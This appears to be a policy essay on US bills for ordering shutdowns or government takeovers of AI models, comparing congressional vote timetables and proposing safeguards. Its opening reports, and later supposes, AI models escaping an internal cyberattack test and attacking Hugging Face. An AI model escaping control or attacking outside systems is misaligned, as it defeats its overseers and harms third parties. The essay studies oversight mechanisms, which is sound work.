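The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out advanced cyberattacks. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Yet the bill might not have covered it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved, as Broadband Breakfast notes. The government could argue that the test ended once the models escaped, but that would not satisfy the second condition.

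The FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses only internally. But the Secretary would have to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and a break-in that killed nobody would not by itself establish that risk.

Suppose a similar break-out happens on 1 March 2027, and the president can order the developer to stop training and using the model, subject to Ackerman's timetable. According to Lau and colleagues, the new Congress will have at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans in the Senate. The table shows how many Republican votes the shutdown would need if 259 Democratic representatives and all 56 Democratic senators supported it, and if the required percentages are of all members.

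| Deadline for the vote | Share needed | Republican votes needed, House | Republican votes needed, Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2027 | Simple majority | 0 | 0 |
| 8 May 2027 | 60 per cent | 2 | 4 |
| 8 July 2027 | 70 per cent | 46 | 14 |
| 8 September 2027 | 80 per cent | 89 | 24 |

Votes from a few Republicans would be enough to keep the shutdown going in May. By September, it would need votes from about half of the Republicans in the House and more than half of those in the Senate. The president would presumably win over some of his own party, but the developer would have had six months to win over others.

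If the engineers had repaired the model by August, a refusal to renew in September would do no harm. Otherwise, the developer could restart the model the next day with the same fault.

The rule would also give the developer less reason to fix its model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order must describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, and the Secretary must lift the order once the danger is gone. A company that wanted its model back would therefore try to fix it. Under Ackerman's timetable, the company could instead wait for the threshold to rise and persuade 21 senators to vote against renewal.

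The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because it would give Congress no part in the decision. On the same dates, the provisional order would expire by 15 April and the final order by 14 July. The Secretary could then renew the final order or let it lapse without a vote. A simple-majority renewal vote would give Congress some control over an order that had lasted four and a half months, without letting a fifth of the Senate end it.

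### A takeover of a leading model

Suppose instead that on 1 March 2027 a hostile government uses AI to attack the American power grid. The president responds by taking over an American developer's best model, along with the data centres that run it, and says the country needs the model for defence.

Under Ackerman's timetable, the president has a week before Congress votes. Officials could use that time to find and repair weaknesses in the grid, which would be a good reason for the takeover. They could also copy the model's weights, use the model to search for weaknesses in computers belonging to the president's opponents, or begin retraining it to favour him.

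In the new Congress, a Republican president would need Democratic votes from the first vote. A president whose party held 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats would not need another party's support until 8 May, 68 days after the takeover. The takeover would therefore go without an effective check for more than two months, even though the same timetable may end a shutdown too soon.

The takeover would be hard to reverse even if Congress then refused to renew it. The government could return the data centres, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that it had deleted every copy of the weights. If officials had secretly retrained the model, the developer might get back a system that still served the president.

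A government may rarely need to take over a model. It could order a dangerous system to be shut down. If it needed a powerful model for defence, it could usually pay the developer to run one, and the developer's staff could see what officials were using it for. That arrangement would not work if the developer refused or if its own managers were part of the threat. Those cases are possible, but they do not justify letting a bare majority activate a takeover power after every attack.

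### Rules that might work better

Drafters could require supermajority votes only for powers that concentrate control, such as taking over an AI model. A small minority could then not end a necessary shutdown, but would keep a veto over the powers where it is most useful. For a takeover, the threshold should start high as well as rise. The government has less need for a low first threshold because it could already order a shutdown immediately. A takeover might need 70 per cent at the first vote and 80 per cent at each renewal, and officials would not be allowed to run the model until the first vote had passed.

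If Congress rallies behind the president as Ackerman expects, the president should be able to get 70 per cent of the vote. But Jamaica's opposition refused several extensions at the first vote, so the government might occasionally lose a power it needed.

Treating custody of a model separately from its use would reduce this drawback. A simple majority could authorize an independent body to seize a model and keep it switched off, for instance if its developer had ignored a shutdown order. The executive would need the larger majority to run the model. A simple majority could also approve a purely defensive contract, provided the developer kept control of the model and recorded every use.

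The government would be tempted to describe a takeover as a restriction to avoid the harder vote. The law should therefore classify an order by its effect, and require the larger majority if the order leaves the executive able to use a model that others cannot. An order that cut off the public but not government agencies would need that majority. Some cases would still be difficult, such as an order that stopped all developers except one that had large contracts with the army.

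Another improvement would be to give the opposition access to the evaluations. The FRONTIER Act would send orders and technical assessments to four congressional committees, all of which the majority party controls. Opposition-led committees of the kind Ackerman proposed would also need the raw test results and the power to order new tests. The developer or the Secretary could leave inconvenient results out of a summary.

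The outside auditors could do much of this work, but the developers would employ them, so they would have a reason to keep the developers happy. The bill tries to limit this with rules on conflicts of interest and an annual official report on the auditors' independence. An opposition-led committee could also choose a second auditor for any model under a shutdown order. During a takeover, the committee would need records of what officials had asked the model to do, because safety tests would not show whether the president was misusing the model.

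Wider access to test results is risky because they can contain trade secrets and may help people misuse a model. The committee could restrict the most sensitive material to a few members, as Ackerman proposed for secrets about terrorism. Those members would have to include some from the opposition for the arrangement to serve its purpose.

Legislatures could also turn lasting restrictions into ordinary law. If a shutdown is still necessary after six months, it is probably time to set safety standards for every developer, and a simple majority should be able to pass them. Permanent safety standards for AI are less worrying than permanent detention powers, because they give the executive nothing to use against its opponents, and companies can challenge them in court.

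If the legislature missed a deadline for legislation, the shutdown would lapse with nothing to replace it. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill introduced by Bernie Sanders, avoids this by halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The industry would have a strong reason to want legislation, but a single vote could impose a restriction with no fixed end, much as Hungary's Act XII did with emergency decrees.

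A milder version would keep a shutdown in force for a fixed period, perhaps three months, and guarantee a vote on a replacement law within that time. In the United States, the president could still veto that law, so a simple majority in Congress could make a restriction permanent only if the president agreed. If the president preferred to let the developer restart the model, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.
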